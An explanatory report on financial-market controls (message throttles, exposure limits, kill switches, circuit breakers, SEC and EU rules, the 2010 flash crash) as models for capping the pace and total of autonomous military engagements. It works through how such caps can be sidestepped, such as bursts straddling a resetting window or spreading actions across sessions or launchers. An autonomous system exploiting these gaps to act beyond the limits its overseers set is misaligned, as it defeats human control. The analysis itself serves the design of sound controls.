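# Trading throttles and pre-trade risk limits as models for capping autonomous military action

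## How an automated order reaches the market, and what a military cap would limit

Computer programs place a large share of the orders on modern financial markets, and exchanges, brokers and regulators impose automatic limits on those programs. Some limits cap how many orders a program may send in a second, and others cap how much a trader may own or owe. Other controls cut off a single trader or stop trading for everyone. Some writers on military AI want comparable limits on weapons and planning systems that act faster than people can supervise. Whether the idea transfers depends on how the financial controls work, how they have failed, and what changes when an enemy is trying to defeat them.

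### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell a very large holding. Offering all of it at once would push the price down before the sale was finished, so the fund uses a program. The program splits the fund's instruction, called the parent order, into many smaller child orders and sends them out over minutes or hours. *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates U.S. futures markets, describes programs that also vary the size and timing of the child orders, often at random. The program can already apply limits at this stage, such as a lowest acceptable price or a maximum share of the market's volume. The trader chooses these settings and need not tell anyone else what they are.

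The fund's orders then travel to the exchange under its broker's identifier, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates U.S. share trading, holds the broker legally responsible for every order that arrives under it. The SEC (2010) described the possible routes when it adopted its rule on market access. With direct market access, a customer's orders pass through the broker's own systems. With sponsored access, they bypass those systems. Some brokers ran no checks on sponsored orders, an arrangement traders called "naked" access, and might not even have known what their customers were doing. The rule ended naked access by requiring pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests that an order must pass before it reaches the venue. Typical checks detect orders that would take the customer past a credit threshold or that look like mistakes.

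A venue is an exchange or other system that matches buy and sell orders. Its front end receives messages, its matching engine pairs the orders, and its back end publishes the resulting prices. The front end can refuse an order. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) lists the checks that the Chicago exchange operator then applied to its E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. No single outright order could exceed 2,000 contracts. A buy order could not be priced more than 12 index points above the last trade, nor a sell order more than 12 points below it. CME also throttled any connection that sent too many messages per second.

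An order that passes these tests goes to the matching engine, which matches the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest. The venue can also limit trading at this stage by suspending matching while still accepting orders.

Once an order is matched, the trade is cleared and then settled. In clearing, a clearing house steps in between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade. In settlement, money and holdings change hands. A limit at this stage is too late to stop that trade, but it can still restrain the firm's next one. The CFTC included clearing organisations among the places where controls could be applied. It also suggested third-party hubs that would monitor orders bound for several venues.

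According to the CFTC, the round trip for a trade on one exchange group's platform fell from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 milliseconds in 2011. Every check adds a little delay, which gives traders a reason to want fewer, and the CFTC worried that they would compete on speed by cutting checks.

### Four kinds of control

The controls along this path differ in what they measure and whom they stop. Limits on pace cap the number of events in a given period. The usual form is the message-rate limit, or throttle, which caps how many orders, changes and cancellations a participant may send. Limits on total exposure cap what a trader holds plus what its open orders would add if filled.

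In an example from the SEC's release, a faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A throttle of 100 orders a second would reduce that to $72 million, but orders would keep going through for as long as the fault lasted. An exposure limit of $10 million would stop the program after roughly 1,670 orders, in under two seconds. But a program that buys and sells in equal amounts can flood a venue with messages while its holdings barely change, so a throttle is needed to limit it. CME's ceiling of 2,000 contracts per order is neither a throttle nor an exposure limit. It catches typing errors, but a program that splits its parent order into small enough pieces never reaches it.

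A kill switch, as the CFTC describes it, cancels all of one participant's open orders at once and blocks new ones until the responsible people allow trading to resume. The trader, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, and the venue could each have one.

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone at a venue, including traders who have done nothing wrong, when the price moves too far. The market-wide breakers that the SEC approved after 2010 trip when the S&P 500 falls 7, 13 and 20 percent from the previous day's close. A separate mechanism pauses trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price stays outside a moving band for 15 seconds.

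### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, U.S. share indexes fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the SEC and the CFTC published a joint report on their investigation that September. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's narrative at length and tests part of it against the exchange's record of every E-mini trade.

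The market was already volatile that day, and the number of buyers was falling. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The joint report does not name the group. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas asset manager, which said it had not intended to disrupt the market.

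The program aimed to make up 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Its limit on pace therefore rose and fell with market volume. Fast traders and other intermediaries bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs bought more and sold shares against them, which carried the fall into the stock market. This trading raised the volume, which let the program sell faster. CME's figures show that about 74,000 contracts changed hands in the five minutes from 2:30 and about 248,000 in the five minutes from 2:40. Nine percent of those volumes is roughly 6,600 and 22,300 contracts, so the program's permitted pace more than tripled while the price was falling. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts.

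At 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the book, under 1 percent of that morning's depth. At that second a CME safeguard called Stop Logic suspended matching. It triggers when a cascade of stop orders (orders that wait until the price reaches a set level) would carry the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points either way. For five seconds traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not trade. Prices steadied when matching resumed and soon began to climb. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back where it had started.

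CME Group argued that the pause worked by giving buyers time to gather. The pause began exactly at the day's low, which fits that explanation. But CME was evaluating its own safeguard four days after the event, and a single episode cannot show what the price would have done without the pause. The larger price limits, then set at a 10 percent fall, were never triggered.

Individual shares fared worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several of them, but by CME's account the orders went to venues that had not slowed trading, and shares of the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded at one cent. Over 20,000 trades across more than 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

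The trading records do not support the claim that high-frequency traders, the firms that trade fastest and most often, caused the crash alone. Many people concluded that they had caused it, and slides for the same study, also titled *The Flash Crash*, cite a June 2010 survey in which over 80 percent of U.S. retail financial advisers chiefly blamed "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading". Kirilenko and colleagues identified the 16 most active accounts among those that bought and sold all day while holding little. These accounts responded to price moves the same way during the crash as before it. Their combined holdings never went much above 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They were not harmless, however, because shortly before the pause they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price dropped sharply further as they did so.

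This study and the joint report are not independent, because the official narrative drew partly on an early version of the paper, and all four of the paper's authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. But other sources also support the conclusion that several causes combined. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit" and pointed to bad economic news from Europe as well as the big sale. The CFTC (2015) later brought a complaint against a trader, Navinder Sarao, alleging that he had used a program to stack four to six exceptionally large sell orders in the E-mini on various days, including 6 May. The agency called this spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel.

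### From flash crash to "flash war"

Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group that drafted the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to a profile in TIME. He is now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. His book *Army of None* (2018) has a chapter on high-frequency trading. According to a review published by AI and Faith, he makes the comparison because trading programs and autonomous weapons both face fast-moving opponents in settings that nobody controls. By then Scharre was using "flash war" for the military equivalent of a flash crash. In Foreign Policy that year, he wrote that regulators had given stock markets circuit breakers and that "battlefields lack these fail-safes".

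In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Scharre explained how automation might take combat out of human control. Each side automates because it fears being slower than the other. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former U.S. deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made worse decisions but made them faster. Eventually large numbers of drones and missiles on both sides react to one another, and each reaction sets off the next. Commanders, like a coach on the sidelines, can change the general guidance but are too slow to step into the play. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a "battlefield singularity".

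Scharre worries about judgement as well as speed. A soldier can make sense of an instruction to defend himself but not start a war. Scharre is not confident that an AI system would understand the consequences as a soldier would.

Scharre extrapolates from the flash crash, a real event, to a flash war, which he raises as a question about what could happen. The systems he sees in service today are much narrower, mainly air and missile defences that can fire automatically once people have switched them on. Countries have had these since at least the 1980s. He finds a speed limit on warfare appealing but says he does not know how anyone would impose one in practice.

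In the 2010 crash, one program sold too much too fast, and then many other programs reacted to the sale and to each other. The term "flash war" describes reactions of this kind. A military's limit on its own systems applies most directly to the initial problem of a single system doing too much before anyone steps in.

### What an action cap would count

An action cap is a preset limit, enforced by software, on the number, pace or total scale of military actions a system may take before a person must authorise more. The basic unit is the engagement, which is one use of force against one target. An air-defence battery might have permission for three engagements in any ten minutes and twelve in all, after which it would hold fire until its commander renewed the permission. The ten-minute limit restricts pace, like a throttle. The total of twelve is an aggregate limit, meaning a limit on the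 sum of many actions, and works like an exposure limit.

Under a cap, a person approves a batch of shots. A cap therefore falls between two familiar arrangements, one in which a person approves every shot and one in which a person switches on an automatic mode and the machine engages every threat it detects, as on the U.S. Navy warships Scharre describes.

The parts of the market line up with military ones roughly as follows.

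| In the market | Military counterpart |
|---|---|
| Parent order | The mission a commander assigns to a system |
| Order (or child order) | An engagement |
| Broker, answerable for every order under its identifier | Commander, answerable for the force that systems under command use |
| Pre-trade check | An automatic test before each engagement |
| Throttle | A cap on engagements per hour or per minute |
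| Exposure limit | A cap on total engagements, or on their total scale |
| Kill switch | A command that withdraws a system's permission to fire |
| Venue, which handles both sides' orders and can halt them all | None: the two sides share no referee |
| Circuit breaker | None in force: a halt would have to bind both sides |

The effect of a cap depends heavily on what it counts. If a battery fires two missiles at one aircraft, that counts as two under a cap on missiles but one under a cap on engagements. A planning system fires nothing, so the counted action might be each target it passes to a unit that can strike. A cap on engagements at the battery would not measure how fast the list of targets was growing.

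## Limits on how fast and how often a trading program may act

The effect of a throttle on trading messages also depends on what it counts and when the count resets. CME publishes enough detail about its throttle to examine both.

### A window that opens with the first message

A trading firm reaches CME through one or more sessions, each of which is a separate logged-in connection. CME counts the messages on each session separately. CME Group's *Messaging Controls* sets out the procedure:

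1. The first message that CME processes on a session opens a three-second window.
2. CME counts the messages that follow, in groups. One group contains new orders, changes to existing orders, several kinds of information request, and messages that fail CME's validity checks. Cancellations form a group of their own.
3. When a group passes its reject threshold, CME refuses further messages and returns an error for each one until the rate falls back below the threshold.
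4. When a group passes a higher limit, the terminate threshold, CME ends the session.
5. If the three seconds pass without a violation, CME sets the count back to zero, and the next message opens a new window.

As of August 2026, CME listed these thresholds:

| Messages | Reject threshold | Terminate threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New orders, changes and information requests | 500 | 750 |
| Cancellations | 1,000 | 1,500 |
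| Mass quotes (one message that posts prices for many contracts) | 400 per second | 750 per second |

The figures for new orders and cancellations have not changed since at least late 2024. An earlier version of CME Group's *Messaging Controls* also had much tighter limits of 100 and 150 on new orders before the market opened. CME no longer lists those limits.

Because CME accepts nothing beyond the reject threshold, a session can reach the terminate threshold only if refused messages still count. A program that resends every refused order will therefore be disconnected. On most sessions, CME also cancels the firm's orders still waiting in the market after a disconnection, according to CME Group's *iLink 3 Binary Order Entry*, so the terminate threshold works like a small kill switch.

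If a trading program makes about five invalid log-in attempts within a minute, CME closes the program's connection points, and an administrator at the trading firm's clearing firm has to contact CME to have them reopened.

### Per-second averages or counts per window

CME publishes its thresholds for new orders and cancellations without a unit. A threshold of 500 lets a session sustain about 167 new orders a second if it is a count for the whole three-second window, but 500 a second, or 1,500 per window, if it is a per-second average.

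The evidence favours the per-second average. CME states that its controls measure transactions per second, and that refusals continue until the number of messages per second drops below the threshold. In a letter to the CFTC, Bryan Durkin (2013), then CME's chief operating officer, also wrote of a "message per second threshold" and of an average rate over three seconds. The limits on mass quotes support the same reading, because CME labels them as per-second figures and their terminate threshold is also 750. If the figure for orders were a count per window, CME would allow three times as many mass quotes as single orders before disconnecting a firm, even though each mass quote contains many prices.

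On this reading, CME counts for three seconds and compares the total with three times the printed figure. Some doubt remains because the figure has no unit, so a cautious firm would plan for the smaller allowance until it had tested the larger one.

### A burst that straddles the reset

CME's own companies disagree about whether the window resets. Durkin called it a rolling window, and so did NEX SEF (2024), a CME-owned trading venue, in a notice to participants. A true rolling window always covers the latest three seconds and never resets. But NEX SEF refers participants to CME's technical documentation for the explanation, which describes a window that opens with a message and then resets. BrokerTec, another CME-owned venue, describes its own throttle in almost the same words. The technical description is more specific and probably more reliable. "Rolling" may only have meant that the windows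 do not start at fixed clock times.

The difference matters because a program can send one burst of orders just before a window resets and another just after. Suppose a program sends one new order at time zero, waits until 2.9 seconds, and then sends 1,499 more within a tenth of a second. That brings the count to 1,500, the most allowed. At 3.0 seconds the window closes without a violation and the count returns to zero. The program's next order opens a new window, and within another tenth of a second it has sent 1,500. CME has now accepted 2,999 orders in about a fifth of a second, nearly twice what the limit allows in three seconds. If 500 were a count per window, the same timing would get 999 orders through.

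The trick does not raise the long-run rate. After the second burst the program must send nothing for almost three seconds, so its average over the two windows is still 500 a second. An exchange may be able to tolerate this, since a short burst does less harm to its systems than a sustained high rate.

This gap would matter more in a military cap. The air-defence battery described earlier had permission for three engagements in any ten minutes, which is a rolling limit. If its software instead counted in ten-minute blocks, it could fire at three targets at the end of one block and three more moments later. A rolling window prevents this, but the software has to store the time of every recent event, whereas a resetting window needs only a single running count. The extra storage is a real burden for an exchange handling thousands of messages a second but trivial for a battery that fires a handful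 of missiles.

### Why cancellations get more room

CME allows twice as many cancellations as new orders. The rule was even more generous to cancellations in 2013, when, according to Durkin, CME refused everything except cancellations once a session had passed its threshold.

Part of the explanation is engineering. *Adaptive volume control* (de Lima, Studnitzer and Kmiec, 2016), a patent owned by CME's main exchange, suggests looser limits for messages that take less processing or improve the system's performance. It gives cancellations as an example of a message type that could have its own limit.

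Risk is another reason to limit cancellations less strictly than new orders, because a cancellation can only reduce what a firm might end up buying or selling. When a program malfunctions and floods the exchange with orders, the firm needs to withdraw them just as its session is closest to the limit. If the exchange refused the cancellations, the unwanted orders would stay in the market for others to trade against. A change to an order, by contrast, can raise the size or move the price, and CME counts changes together with new orders.

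Some exchange rules do restrict or discourage cancellations. On some instruments, NEX SEF enforces a minimum quote life, a set time that must pass before a trader can change or cancel a new order, so that the prices other traders see are more likely to still be available. CME charges firms that send too many messages for the volume they trade. It normally leaves new orders out of the count and exempts firms that send 50,000 or fewer messages a day in a product group, so the charge falls mainly on heavy users who keep changing and cancelling orders. The charge discourages this habit over days, whereas the throttle has to work in an emergency.

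In a weapon system, the closest equivalent to cancelling a trading order is an instruction to abort an attack. There is no reason for a cap on engagements to limit these instructions.

### Purchased capacity in Hong Kong

HKEX, which runs Hong Kong's stock exchange, sells brokers capacity in units called throttles. A standard throttle allows two messages a second, and all incoming messages, including cancellations, count toward the same limit. In HKEX's example, a broker with four throttles sends 12 messages in one second. HKEX accepts the first eight and immediately rejects the last four. For a severe violation, it disconnects the broker's session.

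HKEX's windows last one second and begin exactly on the clock second, so the gap at the edge is easy to find. A broker with four throttles could send eight messages just before the second changes and eight just after. HKEX's guidance deals with the opposite problem, in which a broker that respects the limit still gets a rejection. If a broker sent eight messages in one second and a ninth in the next by its own clock, but all nine arrived in the same second by the exchange's clock, HKEX would reject the ninth. HKEX advises brokers to synchronise their clocks with GPS, but differences in network delay can still push a message into the wrong window, so brokers also need a way to resend rejected messages.

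An exchange that sells the allowance allocates its capacity without regard to how well brokers supervise their programs. A broker that buys more throttles is allowed to send messages faster whether or not its staff can keep up.

### Cboe's limit on unanswered messages

A venue can also limit how many messages are awaiting acknowledgement, rather than how many a firm sends in a given period. Cboe's *Message in Flight Settings* describes such a limit on the company's futures exchange. Each order handler, the program that receives a firm's messages, may have at most 64 messages awaiting acknowledgement from any one matching engine. If the total across all the engines rises above 1,024, the handler stops reading from the firm's connection until the total falls below 960.

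The permitted pace then depends on how quickly the exchange responds. If a matching engine acknowledges each message in one millisecond, a limit of 64 allows up to 64,000 messages a second. If the engine slows to 100 milliseconds, the same limit allows 640. The pace changes without anyone adjusting a setting, and because the limit doesn't use time windows, a burst can't straddle the boundary between two of them. The gap between 1,024 and 960 keeps the handler from switching on and off with every acknowledgement.

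De Lima and colleagues propose a similar design for CME and list several faults in ordinary rate limits. A fixed rate cannot adapt when conditions change. It also acts only after it has measured a burst, so it may reject acceptable messages that arrive afterward. And a user can evade a limit on each session by spreading messages over several sessions. They had a reason to emphasize these faults because they were seeking a patent on the alternative, but the last one follows from the way CME counts, since each session has its own allowance. A cap on each missile launcher would have the same weakness if one planning system could assign targets to ten launchers.

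A drawback of Cboe's method is that messages the handler has not read stay in the queue, so the price may have moved by the time an order reaches the market. A rejection at least tells the trader immediately that the order has failed. Cboe also counts a cancellation as a message like any other, and the connection delivers messages in sequence, so a cancellation can get stuck behind the orders the firm wants to withdraw.

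Applied to weapons, this design would limit how many engagements could await assessment at one time. A system with a limit of two would fire twice and then hold until someone had established what it had hit. When assessment took longer, it would fire less often.

### The European throttle that waits for a person

In the European Union, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues that allow algorithmic trading to limit the number of orders each member sends per second. BrokerTec presents its thresholds as part of complying with this regulation. The Commission also expects real-time monitoring to produce an alert within five seconds. At CME's rate of 500 a second, a faulty program could send 2,500 new orders in that time, so an automatic limit has to act before anyone sees the alert.

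Except for disconnection, all the message limits described so far let traffic resume automatically once it slows or the exchange catches up. European law also requires a limit that stays in force until a person lifts it. A companion regulation, 2017/589, sets this requirement for trading firms rather than venues. Article 15, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires each firm to have "repeated automated execution throttles" that control how many times a trading strategy has been applied. After a number of repeated executions that the firm sets in advance, the system must shut itself off "until re-enabled by a designated staff member".

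Suppose a firm sets the limit at 50 rounds for a strategy that buys, sells and starts again. If each round takes two seconds, the strategy stops after 100 seconds. If a fault makes it run 100 rounds a second, it stops after half a second. Either way it has completed 50 rounds, and it stays off until the designated person acts.

This is the financial control closest to a military action cap, because it allows a set number of actions and then stops the program until a person intervenes. The idea predates the regulation: Durkin's letter quotes a recommendation made in November 2010, six months after the flash crash, by the FIA Principal Traders Group, an association of trading firms. The group proposed counting how often a strategy completes a trade and then re-enters the market without human intervention. After a configurable number of repeats, the system would shut off until a human turned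 it back on.

The European rule leaves the hardest choices to the firm. Article 15 does not set a number or a period over which to count, so a firm could choose a limit so high that the throttle never operates. The firm also has to decide what counts as one application of a strategy. If it counts each parent order once, a program could send thousands of child orders while the count stayed at one. The traders' group avoided some of this vagueness by basing the count on completed trades.

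The rule does not specify what the designated person must check before switching the strategy back on. If that person does so out of habit, the throttle becomes only a short pause. Article 15 is stricter about orders that a pre-trade check has blocked. A firm may send such an order only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the decision, and a designated individual must authorise it. Renewals under a military cap could follow the same procedure, although two approvals would take longer than one.

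CME offers market makers, the firms that continuously quote prices to buy and sell options, an optional control that also counts trades. According to Durkin, a market maker can limit how many separate trades its quotes produce within 15 seconds, or how many different contracts those trades involve. When the firm reaches the limit, CME cancels its remaining quotes. This protects the firm from trading too much before it can update its prices. Counting trades is closer to counting military engagements than counting messages is, since most messages never lead to a trade.

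Durkin opposed detailed rules on any of this. He argued that exchanges should set limits that protect the whole market, clearing firms should set them for their customers, and trading firms should set their own according to their strategies. CME had an interest in avoiding regulation, but one of his suggestions is useful well beyond futures trading. He proposed that a trading firm could tie its throttle to the speed of its risk system, so that its programs would not act faster than the firm could check them. For a weapon, the corresponding limit would depend on how quickly people can review what it has done. If an officer needs two minutes to assess an engagement, a cap above five engagements every ten minutes would let the weapon act faster than the officer can review.

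### What a message limit protects and what it ignores

CME says its throttle is meant to support valid trading while keeping a malfunctioning system from affecting the market. Too many messages from one firm slow the exchange for everyone, and a throttle prevents this without anyone having to assess whether the firm's orders make sense.

A throttle offers little protection against a few large orders or a steady stream of bad ones. At CME's ceiling of 2,000 contracts per order, 38 orders could have offered all 75,000 contracts in the sale that set off the 2010 flash crash. If the selling program had sent a separate order for each of the roughly 35,000 contracts it sold in 13 minutes, it would have averaged about 45 orders a second, less than a tenth of CME's present limit. A throttle also lets through any mistaken order that arrives within the limit. Similarly, a cap of three engagements in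 ten minutes would permit three attacks on friendly aircraft.

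## The SEC market access rule and limits on total exposure

A program can stay within its message limit and still buy far more than its owner can pay for. The main protection against this on U.S. stock exchanges is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It requires a broker to check each order against a limit on the customer's total exposure before the order reaches an exchange, and the customer cannot change that limit.

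### Naked access and the accidents before the rule

*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC's proposal for the rule, states that direct electronic access could save customers time and money and help them keep their strategies secret. Under naked access, a broker checked none of a customer's orders, and some brokers accepted the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls. When the SEC (2010) announced the final rule, its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared naked access to giving car keys to a friend without a licence and letting him drive alone.

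The SEC published its proposal in January 2010, more than three months before the flash crash, so its examples came from earlier accidents. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. The exchange's rules did not let Mizuho cancel the resulting trade. In September 2008 many mistaken orders from one firm briefly pushed Google's share price down 93 percent.

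In September 2009, Southwest Securities, a U.S. broker, announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a smaller broker that traded through it went far past its credit limit. The exchange sent alerts during the day, but Southwest did not respond in time and had nothing in place to stop the orders automatically, so the trading continued until the close.

One of Mizuho's own traders typed in the erroneous order, so naked access was not involved. The rule also covers such cases because it applies to both manual and automated orders, whether a broker trades for itself or for its customers.

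The market access rule does not apply to ordinary futures, as SEC staff explained in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Even if the rule had existed at the time, it would therefore not have covered the E-mini sale that set off the flash crash.

### What the broker must check

*§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) of the Code of Federal Regulations requires controls "reasonably designed" to limit the broker's financial exposure. The broker sets a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading. Both apply "in the aggregate", so the broker has to add up a customer's orders across all the exchanges the customer reaches through it. Where appropriate, the broker also sets narrower limits, such as on one share or one industry.

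The SEC did not prescribe any amounts. Its staff expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure. A broker could comply on paper by setting a threshold too high for any plausible fault to reach, so the rule's effectiveness depends largely on whether examiners challenge the number.

An order that would exceed a threshold must never reach the exchange. SEC staff ruled out "chase and cancel", in which a broker lets the order through and immediately sends a cancellation, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. They also ruled out scrambling the order so that the exchange could not process it, because that could cause the exchange operational problems.

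The broker must also use separate checks to catch mistakes, rejecting orders with unreasonable prices or sizes and orders that appear to be duplicates. An exposure limit cannot replace these checks. In one of the SEC's examples, someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so they count equally against a dollar limit, but a check against the current market price would catch the second one.

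Duplicates are harder to define, because a trader may have good reason to send the same order twice. The rule lets the broker judge orders individually or over "a short period of time", but does not define that period. Judging orders over a period matters when a program repeats an order that is normal on its own.

The broker must also block orders for securities that a customer is not allowed to trade, restrict its trading systems to approved people, and send its surveillance staff an immediate report of every trade. These reports help the broker correct its estimate of a customer's exposure, but they arrive after the trade.

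At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work and document the review. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. The SEC wanted the most senior managers to take responsibility for limits they might otherwise leave to technical staff. Certification makes it difficult for a chief executive to deny responsibility for the limits afterward, though it does not ensure that the controls work.

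The rule may soon change slightly. In June 2026 the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611, a separate rule on the prices at which exchanges may execute trades. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the proposal includes conforming amendments to the market access rule, which refers to Rule 611.

### Why the trader does not control the limit

The rule puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". In its proposal, the SEC wrote that if customers ran the controls, each "would be policing itself", and that a customer may be an unregulated firm. It also reasoned that the broker bears the immediate financial risk of every order sent under its identifier, and that a failure could spread from the broker to the wider market.

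The incentives support this argument, because a trader who exceeds a limit keeps the profit if the trade succeeds, but the broker may have to cover the loss if the trader cannot pay. The engineering supports it too, because if a limit is part of the program that generates the orders, a single fault can both produce bad orders and disable the limit.

A broker can have exclusive control of software it did not write. It can buy a system from a vendor or use one that an exchange provides, as long as the supplier is independent of the customer and only the broker can change the settings. The software can even run on computers at the customer's premises, but the staff warned that the broker would then have to check rigorously, and keep checking, that it still had sole control. An action cap stored on a weapon would be in much the same position, because the unit using the weapon would physically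 possess the software that restricts it.

The rule's one exception lets a broker delegate some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if that customer knows more about the person ultimately placing the orders. The broker may never delegate the financial limits. The SEC thus accepted that someone closer to the trader may be better informed, but let this justify delegation only where the broker's money was not directly at risk.

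Placing the limit with the broker leaves some gaps. Brokers earn money when their customers trade, which gives them a reason to set generous limits. A customer with accounts at three brokers has three separate limits, and no broker has to know about the other two. When a broker trades for itself, the rule does not require the people who control the limit to be independent of the people who trade. Knight Capital, which breached the rule in 2012 when its order router malfunctioned, was a broker with direct access to the exchanges.

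### Counting orders that have not traded yet

The SEC wanted brokers to measure exposure by the orders a customer has entered, without waiting to see which of them trade. A standard way to do this is to assume that every open order on one side of the market will trade in full. A new buy order passes only if:

**current position + all open buy orders + new buy order ≤ limit**

For a new sell order, the position counts with the opposite sign:

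**−current position + all open sell orders + new sell order ≤ limit**

The position is negative if the trader has sold more than it owns, which traders call being short.

Suppose a trader with a limit of 10,000 shares holds 6,000, has open orders to buy another 3,000, and tries to buy 2,000 more. The total is 6,000 + 3,000 + 2,000 = 11,000, so the order fails. The largest buy order that would pass is 1,000 shares. A check that counted only the position would get 6,000 shares, and one that also counted the new order would get 8,000, so both would allow the order. If all the orders were then filled, the trader would own 11,000 shares, 1,000 over the limit.

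The difference is greatest when a program sends orders quickly. Suppose the SEC's faulty program from earlier sends 1,000 orders a second for 300 shares each, and confirmation of each trade takes 50 milliseconds to arrive. By the time the first trade appears in the position, the program has sent 50 orders for a total of 15,000 shares. A 10,000-share limit that counted only completed trades would not have stopped any of them. If the broker counted orders as they went out, it would stop the program after 33 orders, at 9,900 shares.

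Open sell orders do not create room for more buying, because the buy orders might all trade while the sell orders wait. Because the test is this cautious, a trader that posts many orders and expects only a few to trade will use up its limit quickly and have to cancel some orders or ask for a higher limit.

The same test works for a military cap, with attacks under way in place of open orders. Suppose the air-defence battery from earlier, which is permitted twelve engagements in all, has completed nine, has missiles in flight toward two more targets, and detects another two. Engaging both would bring the total to thirteen, so the battery can engage only one. Software that counted only completed engagements would allow both.

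But the military total can only rise until someone renews the permission, because an engagement cannot be undone. By contrast, a trader who has bought 6,000 shares can sell them and recover the whole limit.

### CME's limits on each account

In 2017, CME introduced per-account position limits for its futures, called Inline Credit Controls, although the SEC's rule does not cover those markets. According to CME Group's *CME Account Manager* (2017), the limits are optional, apply to each product separately, and take effect before an order can trade.

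The formula in CME Group's *Calculating ICC Limits* is almost the same as the one above. CME takes the contracts in open buy orders, adds those the account has bought that day and subtracts those it has sold. It does the reverse for the selling side. One of its examples starts with a limit of 100 contracts in each direction:

| Event | Room left to buy | Room left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Order to buy 10 | 90 | 100 |
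| Trader raises the order to 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All 20 trade | 80 | 120 |
| Order to sell 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All 20 trade | 100 | 100 |

At the end, the account has traded 40 contracts and its full limit is available again. A faulty program could repeat this cycle all day, losing a little each time, and never reach the limit. A limit on gross trading, which adds purchases and sales together, would eventually stop it. A cap on autonomous military action has to keep a running total in the same way.

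Every account also starts the day with a recorded position of zero, whatever it really holds. If an account has a limit of 100 contracts and buys 100 on Monday, it can buy another 100 on Tuesday. After five days it could own 500, unless some other limit stopped it. CME's control therefore limits how much a position can change in one day, but not its total size. The count resets at 4:07 p.m. Chicago time, so an account could buy its full allowance shortly before then and again when trading resumes, much as a program can send one burst of messages just before a throttle resets and another just after. Open orders that remain valid overnight do carry over into the next day's count.

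CME weights some contracts by their risk. An option whose price moves half as much as the underlying future counts as half a contract. CME fixes these weights at the start of each day, so they go out of date when the market moves sharply. A trader with 200 options at a weight of 0.5 has a recorded exposure of 100 contracts. If the true weight rises to 0.9 during the day, the real exposure rises to 180, but the recorded figure stays at 100 until the next session. A military cap that weighted each attack by the number of people expected near the target would have the same problem if it relied on an estimate from that morning.

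The clearing firm and the firm that executes the trades can each set a limit on the same account. Each can see the other's limit but cannot change it, and the stricter one applies. Either firm can therefore tighten the restriction alone, but loosening it may take both. Traders can view the limits but not change them, according to CME Group's *Managing ICC Credit Controls / Product Limits*. The administrators who set limits can set up an email alert for when an account reaches a chosen share of its limit, such as 80 percent.

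If nobody has set a limit for a product, CME's default policy lets the order through, subject to the firm's overall credit limit. A new product could therefore lack its own limit because nobody remembered to set one. An administrator can set the policy to reject such orders instead. For weapons, the safer default would be to refuse any type of engagement without a set limit.

In its answers to a survey by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, CME said that clearing firms must set an overall credit limit on the total margin that each trading firm's positions and orders require. Margin is the deposit that a trader puts up against possible losses. The overall limit is useful because per-product limits don't show how much risk an account has taken on in total. An account with a limit of 100 contracts in each of ten products could buy 1,000 contracts in all. CME keeps a record of every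 change to a limit for at least five years.

### Hard blocks and soft blocks

European regulators have been more specific than the SEC about who may override a limit. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) sets out what it expects of trading firms and the national regulators that supervise them. The briefing draws on a review that began after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms in the review had pre-trade checks, but they ran them differently and not always robustly. The briefing is not binding, though the EU regulation behind it is.

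ESMA distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. Every firm that trades by algorithm must have hard blocks on price, order value, order volume, number of messages and repeated execution. The block on repeated execution is the throttle that stays shut until a person turns it back on. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader before the order goes out, but the trader can override it. Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them.

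Suppose a firm puts a soft block at €5 million per order and a hard block at €20 million. A trader who enters an order for €8 million gets a warning, checks the order and sends it. If the same trader enters €80 million by mistake, the hard block should stop the order, and the trader should have no way to override it.

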